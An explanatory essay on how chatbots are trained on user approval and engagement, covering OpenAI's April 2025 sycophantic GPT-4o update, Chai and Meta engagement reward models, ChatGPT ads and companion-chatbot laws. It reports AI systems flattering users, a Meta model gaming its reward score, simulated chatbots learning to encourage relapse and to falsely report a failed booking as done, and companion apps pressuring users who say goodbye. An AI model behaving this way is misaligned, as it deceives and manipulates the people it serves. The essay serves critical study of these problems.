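OpenAI also began to learn from its users, who could give far more feedback than 40 contractors. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, described training based partly on one-click feedback. In passages reproduced in ziyunli's online notes, people involved in the work said that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that their choices helped train GPT-4o, the default model. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

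This removed one weakness of InstructGPT, which was that contractors had to guess what a user meant by her question. But it made another weakness worse, because the user may not know whether the answer is correct, which is often why she asked, and the flattery is now directed at the person rating the answer.

Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these signals showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but they were very popular. One person who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that the effect on daily active users was "a 'wow' bump". A model could therefore become more popular without becoming much better at science or reasoning. This doesn't prove that the new users gained nothing, because a clearer or friendlier answer can help people without raising a science score. Some employees warned that overusing the signals could make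 the model unsafe.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's main account of what happened next is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025. To update ChatGPT, the company trains a model on sample answers and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow OpenAI's published rules for model behavior (the Model Spec), and whether users like them. The company weights each signal, much as Facebook weighted likes and comments.

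The April update combined changes that made better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It thought the user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, since people sometimes favor agreeable answers.

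OpenAI has not published the weights, so this example of how such a shift can happen uses invented numbers. A man asks whether to put his savings into a restaurant that has no customers yet.

| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total if thumbs has weight 0.2 | Total if thumbs has weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank: points out the risk | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.25 |
| Flattering: calls the plan visionary | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

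The primary reward is higher for the frank answer in both cases, but training pushes the assistant toward the flattering answer once the thumbs reward has a weight above one-third.

Before a launch, OpenAI checked a model in four main ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
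| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, choices between two answers, and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |

OpenAI called the offline evaluations "a proxy" for how useful a model is. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". Sharma and colleagues had released their sycophancy test materials in 2023, after using them on two OpenAI models. Those tests might have missed some of the April model's sycophancy, since some of them concern factual answers and the model's most obvious fault was extravagant praise.

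The company therefore had to choose between favorable A/B test results and the testers' unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In HEART terms, happiness and engagement had both risen. The testers had noticed a fault that none of the measures covered, and they had no figure to weigh against the test results.

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT said it had potential. OpenAI wrote that the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

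By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it reduced much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report details that OpenAI left out. Engineers had built many candidates for the April update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one of these, which the company later called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that A/B tests include "usage patterns" but didn't report the patterns for this model.

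The accounts differ more seriously about the warning. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to validate users and to keep the conversation going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both versions could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, or if testers recorded the problem as one of tone. Even so, the employees' version implies that the company had a more precise warning than "slightly off" suggests.

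The feedback training may also not have been entirely new. OpenAI's post-mortem presents the thumbs reward as an addition made in April, but the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes learning from thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI normally shapes its models. The Wall Street Journal's sources say that head-to-head choices had already influenced GPT-4o. The update probably increased OpenAI's reliance on user approval rather than starting it.

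GG, the late March version that OpenAI restored, also had problems. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", but Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. The company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding. Altman had received strange emails from enthralled users in March, weeks before HH came out, so the rollback removed the most extreme case of a problem that already existed.

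Bad instructions from OpenAI may explain part of the model's behavior. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback. By his account, the earlier prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and OpenAI then revised the prompt. If the text is authentic, it may well have made things worse. The partial success of Sunday night's change shows that instructions made a difference. But OpenAI went on to replace the whole model, and it later wrote that system prompts usually affect a model's answers less than training does.

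### Approval, return visits and time spent

OpenAI blamed its feedback signals and its lack of tests. Those faults differ from training an assistant to maximize the time people spend with it, though critics often treat them as the same. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarized the New York Times investigation as finding that OpenAI had optimized ChatGPT specifically for interaction rates. The investigation reports that updates raised usage and that the company looked at return rates when comparing candidates, but not that anyone trained HH on time spent or return visits.

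Usage can affect a model in two ways. If it is a reward in training, the model is adjusted repeatedly to increase it. If it only helps managers choose between finished candidates, the pressure toward higher usage is much weaker. Suppose a company has five candidates whose return rates are random draws from a bell curve. Picking the highest gains the company, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations over a typical candidate, and the result can't be more habit-forming than the most habit-forming of the five. But this selection is repeated with each update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and if return visits help decide which candidate is chosen each time, engineers will learn what kind of candidate gets chosen.

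Thumbs ratings helped shape HH in training, and it then did better in the A/B test on both user preference and daily return visits. Return visits therefore provided no check on user approval. Bing's engineers had avoided a similar mistake because sessions per user eventually fell when search results got worse, but flattered users have no comparable reason to leave.

An assistant can also learn to prolong conversations without being rewarded for their length. If people give more thumbs-up ratings to answers that end with an eager offer to continue, training on those ratings will produce more such offers. HH's tendency to keep conversations going is therefore consistent with OpenAI's explanation and isn't evidence of a hidden target for time spent.

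One report describes a more direct influence. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* summarizes an article by The Information, a technology news site, which found signs that engagement metrics were beginning to take precedence in the later stages of training. It says some employees objected. This account is secondhand and doesn't specify which metrics OpenAI used or whether it used them as rewards or to compare models.

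It is also uncertain whether most people disliked HH. The complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, while the people in the A/B test had been satisfied, so a company that cared only about satisfaction could have kept the model. The better reason to withdraw it was that it gave people bad advice about their ideas and their lives. Even when that advice pleased users, it did not meet the 2021 definition of helpfulness as acting in their best interests.

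### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI's two statements contain more than a dozen promises between them. These are the ones that matter most for the choice of target.

| Promise in spring 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launches | Kept for GPT-5: OpenAI published scores in August 2025 |
| Extend testing beyond sycophancy | Partly kept: OpenAI added tests in October 2025, including one for emotional reliance |
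| Let users choose among default personalities | Kept by October 2025 |
| Treat behavior problems as grounds to block a launch, even if A/B tests look good | Unclear: OpenAI published GPT-5's sycophancy scores without a limit that would have stopped its release |
| Give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction | Unclear: neither statement explains how OpenAI would measure it |

The testing promise has the best evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent among paying users. OpenAI published only these relative changes, not how often sycophantic answers occurred.

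That is a substantial improvement, and it shows that a company can train against flattery once it decides to measure it. But a model trained to lower a sycophancy score may learn to avoid only the flattery the scorer recognizes. The results from real conversations are somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI didn't write those prompts.

After working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI used the October tests to compare two versions of ChatGPT's default model in sensitive conversations. It reported that responses that fell short of its desired behavior had dropped by 65 to 80 percent.

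The promise to block launches is harder to check. OpenAI said it would formally approve a model's behavior before each release and would hold back a model based on testers' impressions alone. This directly addresses the April decision, and it would give designers who had watched people use the product the power to stop a launch, which they seldom had at the web companies. But if testers' doubts had stopped a release since then, the public would probably not know, because outsiders see only the models that a company releases. The next disputed launch would be a better test of the promise than anything OpenAI has published.

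Keeping such a promise has a commercial cost. Some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o, and The Information reported that a slowdown in ChatGPT's growth began with its release. Early in 2026, OpenAI's leaders told investors that growth had recovered thanks to two updates that gave the model a warmer personality and made it better at workplace tasks. Because the updates did both, it's unclear how much of the recovery came from warmth. The warmer personality was not necessarily a return to flattery, since a warm assistant can still disagree with people.

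OpenAI never promised to stop learning from users' approval. The part of GPT-5 that chooses which model answers a question learns partly from how often users prefer its responses and from measured correctness. In December 2025, two months after Turley had set a target for daily active users, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach and could now benefit from the engagement it brought.

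## Chatbots trained to keep people talking, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's published accounts of how it trains ChatGPT do not list longer conversations or more frequent visits among the rewards. But some makers of social chatbots, which play friends, partners or fictional characters, have published papers in which they name engagement as their goal and describe how they trained for it.

### Chai's labels from the log

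Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to such characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, reasoned that a chatbot made for small talk exists to entertain, and that people who enjoy it will talk for longer and come back. What the company most wanted to raise was the return rate after 30 days, but each test of that takes a month. Paying contractors to rank replies, as OpenAI had done for InstructGPT, was slow and expensive. Chai therefore took three kinds of label from its own app:

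- **Continuation:** a reply counts as engaging if the user goes on to send a set number of further messages. Requiring two worked best.
- **Retry:** a reply counts as bad if the user presses the button for a different one.
- **Stars:** a reply counts as good if the user gives it enough stars out of four. The app asked for a rating on about 5 percent of replies.

Star ratings were the most direct measure of users' opinions, but they were the least useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84 percent of the replies they rated, so a top rating provided little information.

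Chai used the labels to train reward models. For each user message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies, a reward model scored them, and the app showed the highest-scoring one. The chatbot was GPT-J, a tiny model by today's standards. Chai had fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland.

In a 30-day A/B test on new users, Chai compared three of these reward models with the same chatbot without one.

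| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in return rate at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in 100 new users would normally be active on day 30, the best version would raise that to 13. The abstract also mentions conversations up to 70 percent longer, but the largest gain in the detailed results is 54 percent, and part of that came from switching to a different chatbot.

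The reward model that lengthened conversations the most did the least to improve the return rate. A confusing or provocative reply can keep someone typing, but apparently it gives them less reason to come back than replies they don't want to replace. Conversation length was therefore a poor proxy even for a company that wanted only engagement.

### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta has applied a more elaborate version of this method to the characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model, built over about 15 months from early 2024. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

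The team wanted to raise two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days in a week on which a user is active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among active users. Suppose that in one week, one user sends 70 messages over seven days, another sends 6 over two days, and a third sends none. They were active on 9 of 21 possible days, so breadth is 43 percent, and depth is 38 messages. If the second user stops using the chatbot, breadth falls to 33 percent but depth rises to 70. Depth can rise because casual users have left, which is a good reason to report both measures.

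Engineers can't calculate how a small change to a model will affect next week's visits, so they needed a score to train on. Meta trained a reward model on annotators' choices of the more engaging of two replies. It trained other models on logs to predict whether a user would, for example, send another message within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up. In each cycle, Meta collected recent conversations, generated several replies to each and trained the chatbot to imitate the highest-scoring ones. It then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores further. Finally, it ran a week-long A/B test, usually with 10 percent of traffic in each group.

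The last column of this table shows how often the reward model scored the new version's replies to users' prompts higher than the old version's. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance.

| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Reward model prefers new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | August 2024 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52% |
| 9 | September 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 54% |
| 10 | September 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 64% |
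| 11 | October 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 67% |
| 12 | November 2024 | +0.1%* | −2.9% | 71% |
| 13 | January 2025 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 59% |
| 14 | February 2025 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68% |
| 15 | March 2025 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 56% |

Before the launch, Meta had run small A/B tests only on versions 2, 3 and 4. They showed gains of less than 1 percent in breadth and 2 to 3 percent in depth.

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight later versions as improvements on both measures, but their own figures show six, and only four of those had gains clearly larger than chance on both. If the gains accumulated from one version to the next and lasted, users would have been active on about 21 percent more days, and active users would have done about 74 percent more. A one-week test can't show whether the gains lasted, and part of version 13's jump may only have recovered what version 12 lost. Some of the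 increase also came from pictures. Version 9 could draw an image on request, and version 10 could send one unprompted, which Nie and colleagues call the main driver of that version's engagement.

### When the score went up and engagement didn't

Version 12 is a clear case of Goodhart's law. On users' prompts, the reward model gave it the higher score 71 percent of the time, the best rate of any version. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, the rate was only 44 percent, and real users became less active. The chatbot had learned to raise its score on one kind of conversation, including where the score was unreliable.

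In response, Meta decided that a new version should win less than 65 percent of the reward model's comparisons, and ideally about 60 percent, because a higher figure suggests that the chatbot is exploiting the score. This limit is only a rough guide. Version 11 had already exceeded 65 percent and done well. Version 14 exceeded the limit after Meta set it and brought the largest gain in breadth, although Nie and colleagues write that the versions made under the limit kept to it.

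The team had more trouble with thumbs-up reactions. Users often ignored a clarifying question and saved their thumbs-up for the final answer, so a model trained on those reactions favored long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues compared the result to the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Positive reactions were also more common in some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, so a model could predict them from the kind of conversation without using the quality of the reply.

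Meta concluded that signals such as predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversations were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, so it used them only to help choose which replies the chatbot should imitate. Although Meta's team was openly pursuing engagement, it was more cautious on this point than OpenAI had been in April 2025.

Its other safeguards mostly concern content. Automatic classifiers check new characters, users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and block those that break the rules. People review doubtful or reported characters, and each new version has to pass automated tests and withstand testers' attempts to provoke bad behavior. The engineers also watch for stylistic habits, which can be hard to remove. When they hid emojis from the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot was copying earlier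 messages. None of the paper's metrics measures whether people wanted to spend more time with the characters.

### More conversation for the same sales

Engagement can become the target even where the user has an obvious task. Gorgias, which supplies an AI agent to online shops, wanted its shopping assistant to judge better when to recommend a product and when to ask a question. *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (Jarboui and Memari, 2025) describes a method that decides based on how evenly a search's relevance scores are spread across a shop's products. In a nail-supply shop, "nails" matches hundreds of items about equally well, so the assistant asks what the customer has in mind. In a general beauty shop, the same search matches only a few items, so the assistant recommends one.

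That is a sensible way to deal with vague requests, but Jarboui and Memari measured success by the average number of exchanges per session. In an A/B test on real customers, conversations became longer, but the share that ended in a purchase did not change significantly. Almost 70 percent of shoppers' first messages were about a product's details, use or availability. A usability engineer would normally consider it a flaw if customers needed more exchanges to make the same purchase. The questions may have led some customers to a product that suited them better, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure that.

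### Training that singles out susceptible users

Chai and Meta reported averages over large groups of users, which can hide what happens to a few. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) examined this problem with simulated users, because an experiment on real ones would have been costly and ethically doubtful. They repeatedly trained a small version of Llama 3, which already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from another language model playing the user.

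In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement. The chatbot could see a short description of each user's character. When only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, it learned to recognize and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible.

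A company could easily miss this. If encouragement raises the share of thumbs-ups from 40 to 90 percent among the 2 percent of users who want it, approval across all users rises by one percentage point, and an A/B test shows a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't help much, because the harmful models often scored about the same as the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but backfired in a simulated booking service, where the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.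 With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The main weakness of the experiments is their reliance on simulated users. Williams and colleagues wrote the feedback rules themselves and concede that the rules don't represent real users in every setting. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn through training to identify people who reward bad advice, if something in the conversation distinguishes them. Simulations can't establish how many such people there are, or whether a commercial chatbot has done this.

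### Answering a goodbye

Chat logs seldom show what a user wants, but people who talk to companion chatbots sometimes make it clear that they want to leave by saying goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found a farewell in 12 to 23 percent of conversations with three chatbots, and more often in long ones. They then tested how six popular companion apps respond to a farewell. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and said it was leaving. The abstract calls these "real farewells", although the user was simulated and only the apps' replies were real.

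Five of the apps answered with emotional pressure an average of 37 percent of the time. The rate was 59 percent on PolyBuzz, 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 27 percent on Character.ai and 14 percent on Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate study, other people read the same kinds of reply and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

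| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" first | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
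| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reported an increase in engagement of up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because people who got a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing more. The most effective reply kept people for an extra minute and a half.

Three-quarters of the people who kept writing said again that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. Curiosity and anger accounted for much of the extra activity, and the researchers found no evidence that enjoyment contributed. In a follow-up experiment, people who had been promised "one more thing" expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who got a neutral farewell. In the two-selves model, the conversation after the goodbye is the second phase of the visit, except that the user has announced when it begins.

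The last column gives reason to doubt that the market will solve the problem. Clinging and threatening replies made people want to quit, so a company that watches its return rate has reason to remove them. The promise of one more thing kept people talking longest and did not make them want to quit. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that tactics people don't notice may be especially harmful for this reason. But his experiments covered only single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, and users might well tire of the tactic after a month.

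The study also doesn't show what caused the replies. They could come from engagement training, a company's instructions, or the novels and role-play that these models learn from, and some popular characters are probably written to be possessive. Chai, which had published its method of training for engagement, had the lowest rate of such replies among the five apps.

### The case for companion chatbots

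The makers argue in their defense that people come to these products for company and entertainment. Irvine and colleagues call being engaging the inherent goal of a social chatbot, and Nie and colleagues point to the millions who use such products. The argument is stronger for social chatbots than it was for feeds. Someone who spends an evening inventing a story with a character has no task that a shorter conversation would finish sooner, so a longer one may just mean a better evening. Meta's characters also got better at following their creators' instructions. By the team's measure, they broke those instructions in 27 percent of cases in version 2 and 6 percent in version 8. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI companions reduce loneliness.

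The defense doesn't apply when a user says goodbye, because she has already said what she wants. Companion apps also don't have to respond this way, and Flourish didn't. But it is only one app, and its maker is a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras at the time.

General assistants differ from these products mainly in what their makers can check. Nie and colleagues note that people expect an assistant to be knowledgeable and truthful, which standard tests in subjects such as math and programming can partly measure. A pleasant chat has no correct answer, so companies measure engagement instead. Meta's Version 7 scored 50.5 percent on a test of hard math problems, compared with 68 percent for the general-purpose Llama model it was built from, and Meta launched it anyway. OpenAI, by contrast, had limited its GPT-4o rollback partly to protect such skills. But these tests do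 not limit how an assistant talks to someone who wants sympathy or advice about a marriage.

### Laws on companion chatbots

California passed the first broad state law on these chatbots in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025), a legislative analysis, describes the law's purpose as addressing the risks of emotional manipulation. The law itself, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), contains little about engagement. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who mention suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break every three hours, which does nothing about a tactic that works in a minute and a half.

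Washington and Oregon went further in March 2026, passing laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. Washington's law requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*. While the bill was pending, OPB's *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots* (2026) gave excessive praise and simulated distress as examples. According to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*, Oregon's law requires operators to keep chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors.

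These rules would probably stop a chatbot from telling a 15-year-old that it exists only for her. They may not cover "one more thing", which relies on curiosity rather than an emotional relationship. Washington's engagement rule also protects only minors, while adults get a reminder every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users already know this, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond.

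Lawmakers have also struggled to define which chatbots their laws cover. Washington's law exempts general virtual assistants and some business chatbots, but IAPP's *A View from DC* warns that a company's chatbot could easily count as a "companion" if the company uses it to build loyalty or engagement. An assistant that remembers a user's divorce and asks about it the next day would be hard to classify.

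## Growth targets, advertising and promises at the assistant companies, 2025 to 2026

These state laws do little to limit how a general assistant such as ChatGPT gets adults to keep returning, so users depend mainly on the companies' own rules. OpenAI published several such rules in 2025 and 2026, while also setting a growth target for ChatGPT and building an advertising business on it.

### A question at the end of the answer

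In the spring of 2025 Kevin Systrom, a co-founder of Instagram, complained that AI companies were pursuing engagement the way earlier consumer apps had. Chatbots kept ending their answers with another question, which he thought was meant to get one more message out of him. He wanted the companies to work on better answers instead. OpenAI replied by pointing to its Model Spec, under which ChatGPT may ask for details it lacks but should usually attempt an answer first.

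That reply covers only some of the questions. Someone who asks how much tax she owes gets a better answer if ChatGPT asks which country she lives in. But when ChatGPT offers to turn a finished answer into a table, she already has what she asked for. Her reply counts as engagement in both cases. Systrom inferred a motive from the chatbots' behavior, but training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can produce the same behavior without anyone intending it.

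PPC Land (2026) reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced sponsored follow-up questions in November 2024. It aimed to charge advertisers more than $50 per thousand showings, over four times the top price of an ordinary display ad. At $50, each showing would earn Perplexity 5 cents, whether or not the question helped the reader. Perplexity said that brands' spending did not influence its answers.

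### What OpenAI said it was optimizing for

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on August 4, 2025, that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". This is almost exactly the standard that Gould's team applied to the Olympic Message System. OpenAI added that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and it began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions.

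In the next paragraph, OpenAI said it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Its servers record every return visit, but they can't record whether a woman who asked about her lab results then had a better talk with her doctor. The company said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness but didn't describe a measure. The web companies rarely stopped a launch that their figures supported for the sake of a goal they didn't regularly measure.

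### Code Orange and code red

Two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of it from four employees with access to the company's Slack. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

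The target of 5 percent growth in more than two months was modest by ChatGPT's own standards. According to PPC Land, its weekly users had grown fourfold in the year to August 2025, or about 12 percent a month. If OpenAI needed an alarm to reach the target, growth had probably slowed a great deal.

A company can reach such a target in two ways. If 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, on an average of three days each, it has about 343 million users on a typical day, and 5 percent more would be 360 million. OpenAI could get there by attracting 40 million new weekly users who visit as often as the others, or by raising the average among its existing users from 3 days a week to 3.15. The extra visits would count the same whether they came from a teacher who has started planning lessons with ChatGPT or a lonely man who has started saying good morning to it.

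The target was consistent with OpenAI's August statement, which set aside time spent and clicks as measures of success but kept return visits. The company calls its aim "healthy engagement". The word "healthy" matters only if someone measures it separately from engagement, and the reported goal includes no such measure.

On December 2 Altman went further and declared a "code red". A new version of Google's Gemini had overtaken OpenAI's models on benchmark tests the month before. PPC Land reports that he directed the company's resources toward improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Competition therefore delayed advertising, the business that critics of engagement feared most. But Altman also asked in December for the "better use of user signals" described earlier, and OpenAI announced its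 ads only 45 days after the code red.

### Ads in ChatGPT

In October 2024, Altman told an audience at Harvard that he hated ads and found combining them with AI "uniquely unsettling". Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026) quotes him as saying that ads somewhat misalign a user's incentives with the company's. At the time, he planned to charge rich customers so that others could use ChatGPT for free.

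The announcement of January 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, came with five principles. In shortened form, they are:

- Advertising must support OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads do not influence answers, and they are always separate and clearly labeled.
- Conversations stay private from advertisers, and OpenAI never sells users' data to them.
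- Users can turn off personalization, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them.
- OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

A company can keep the pledge on time spent and still train on thumbs-up ratings, choose the model that brings people back more often, or set a target for daily active users, as OpenAI had done three months earlier. In its 2018 reform, Facebook likewise gave up some of the time people spent on it while protecting daily use.

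On February 9, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on logged-in adults in the United States who used the free plan or Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI described the start of the test in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* and added later steps to the same post. Free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day, so OpenAI was in effect offering extra messages in exchange for seeing ads.

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
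|---|---|
| February 9 | Test begins in the United States; advertisers pay per thousand showings |
| March 26 | OpenAI announces pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
| May | Advertisers can pay per click and buy ads themselves through an online tool; OpenAI plans pilots in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea |
| August 31 | Ads available in over 40 countries |
| October | Ads available in 89 countries; picture ads appear while ChatGPT generates an image |
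| November | Outside firms help fill unused ad space |

The change in pricing affects what OpenAI gains from a conversation. In *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), OpenAI called a click "a meaningful signal that an ad was relevant". Nine months earlier, it had listed clicks among the measures it did not want to use to judge ChatGPT. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about ads and the second is about the assistant. But OpenAI now employs people whose results are measured in clicks, alongside colleagues whose goal is to help users get what they came for, which is much harder to measure.

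Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes the October format as advertising in the processing time between prompts. *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (OpenAI, 2026) shows picture ads for a grocery brand on the screen while ChatGPT makes an image. The user would have been waiting anyway, so the ad takes none of her time, but OpenAI can now earn money from a delay that a usability engineer would try to remove.

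That month The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* reported a flurry of new tools for advertisers. People who have sold ads for a social network will know how to raise ad revenue by showing more ads or getting users to visit more often, and they may also know which mistakes to avoid.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

The clearest account of the system is EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). It describes roughly this sequence:

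1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It uses these to find ads with a similar meaning.
2. A language model trained for the purpose reads the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks score each candidate for eligibility, relevance and likely engagement. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting, OpenAI's policies and the campaign's budget, and remove duplicates.
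4. An auction decides which ad appears and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check drops any ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer.

Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that the model in the second step can follow what a user wants over several messages. A man who mentions a bad knee and asks about running shoes ten messages later could get an ad that fits both. Search engines usually get less information from a query.

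OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* describes the auction as relevance-weighted and second-price, and suggests that advertisers who pay per click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. In a common form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If a shoe shop bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8 and a car insurer bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4, the shop wins with a score of 2.4 to the insurer's 2.0. The shop pays the lowest bid that would have matched the insurer's score, which is 2.0 divided by 0.8, or $2.50 a click. The weighting makes irrelevant ads expensive to place, which is good for users as well as for OpenAI.

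The advertising services, models and code run separately from the system that writes replies. If the ad system fails, the answer arrives on time without an ad. According to Stellar Moments, a site that summarized an interview with OpenAI's head of ads, the answering model has no information about which ad is on the screen unless the user presses a button to ask ChatGPT about the ad.

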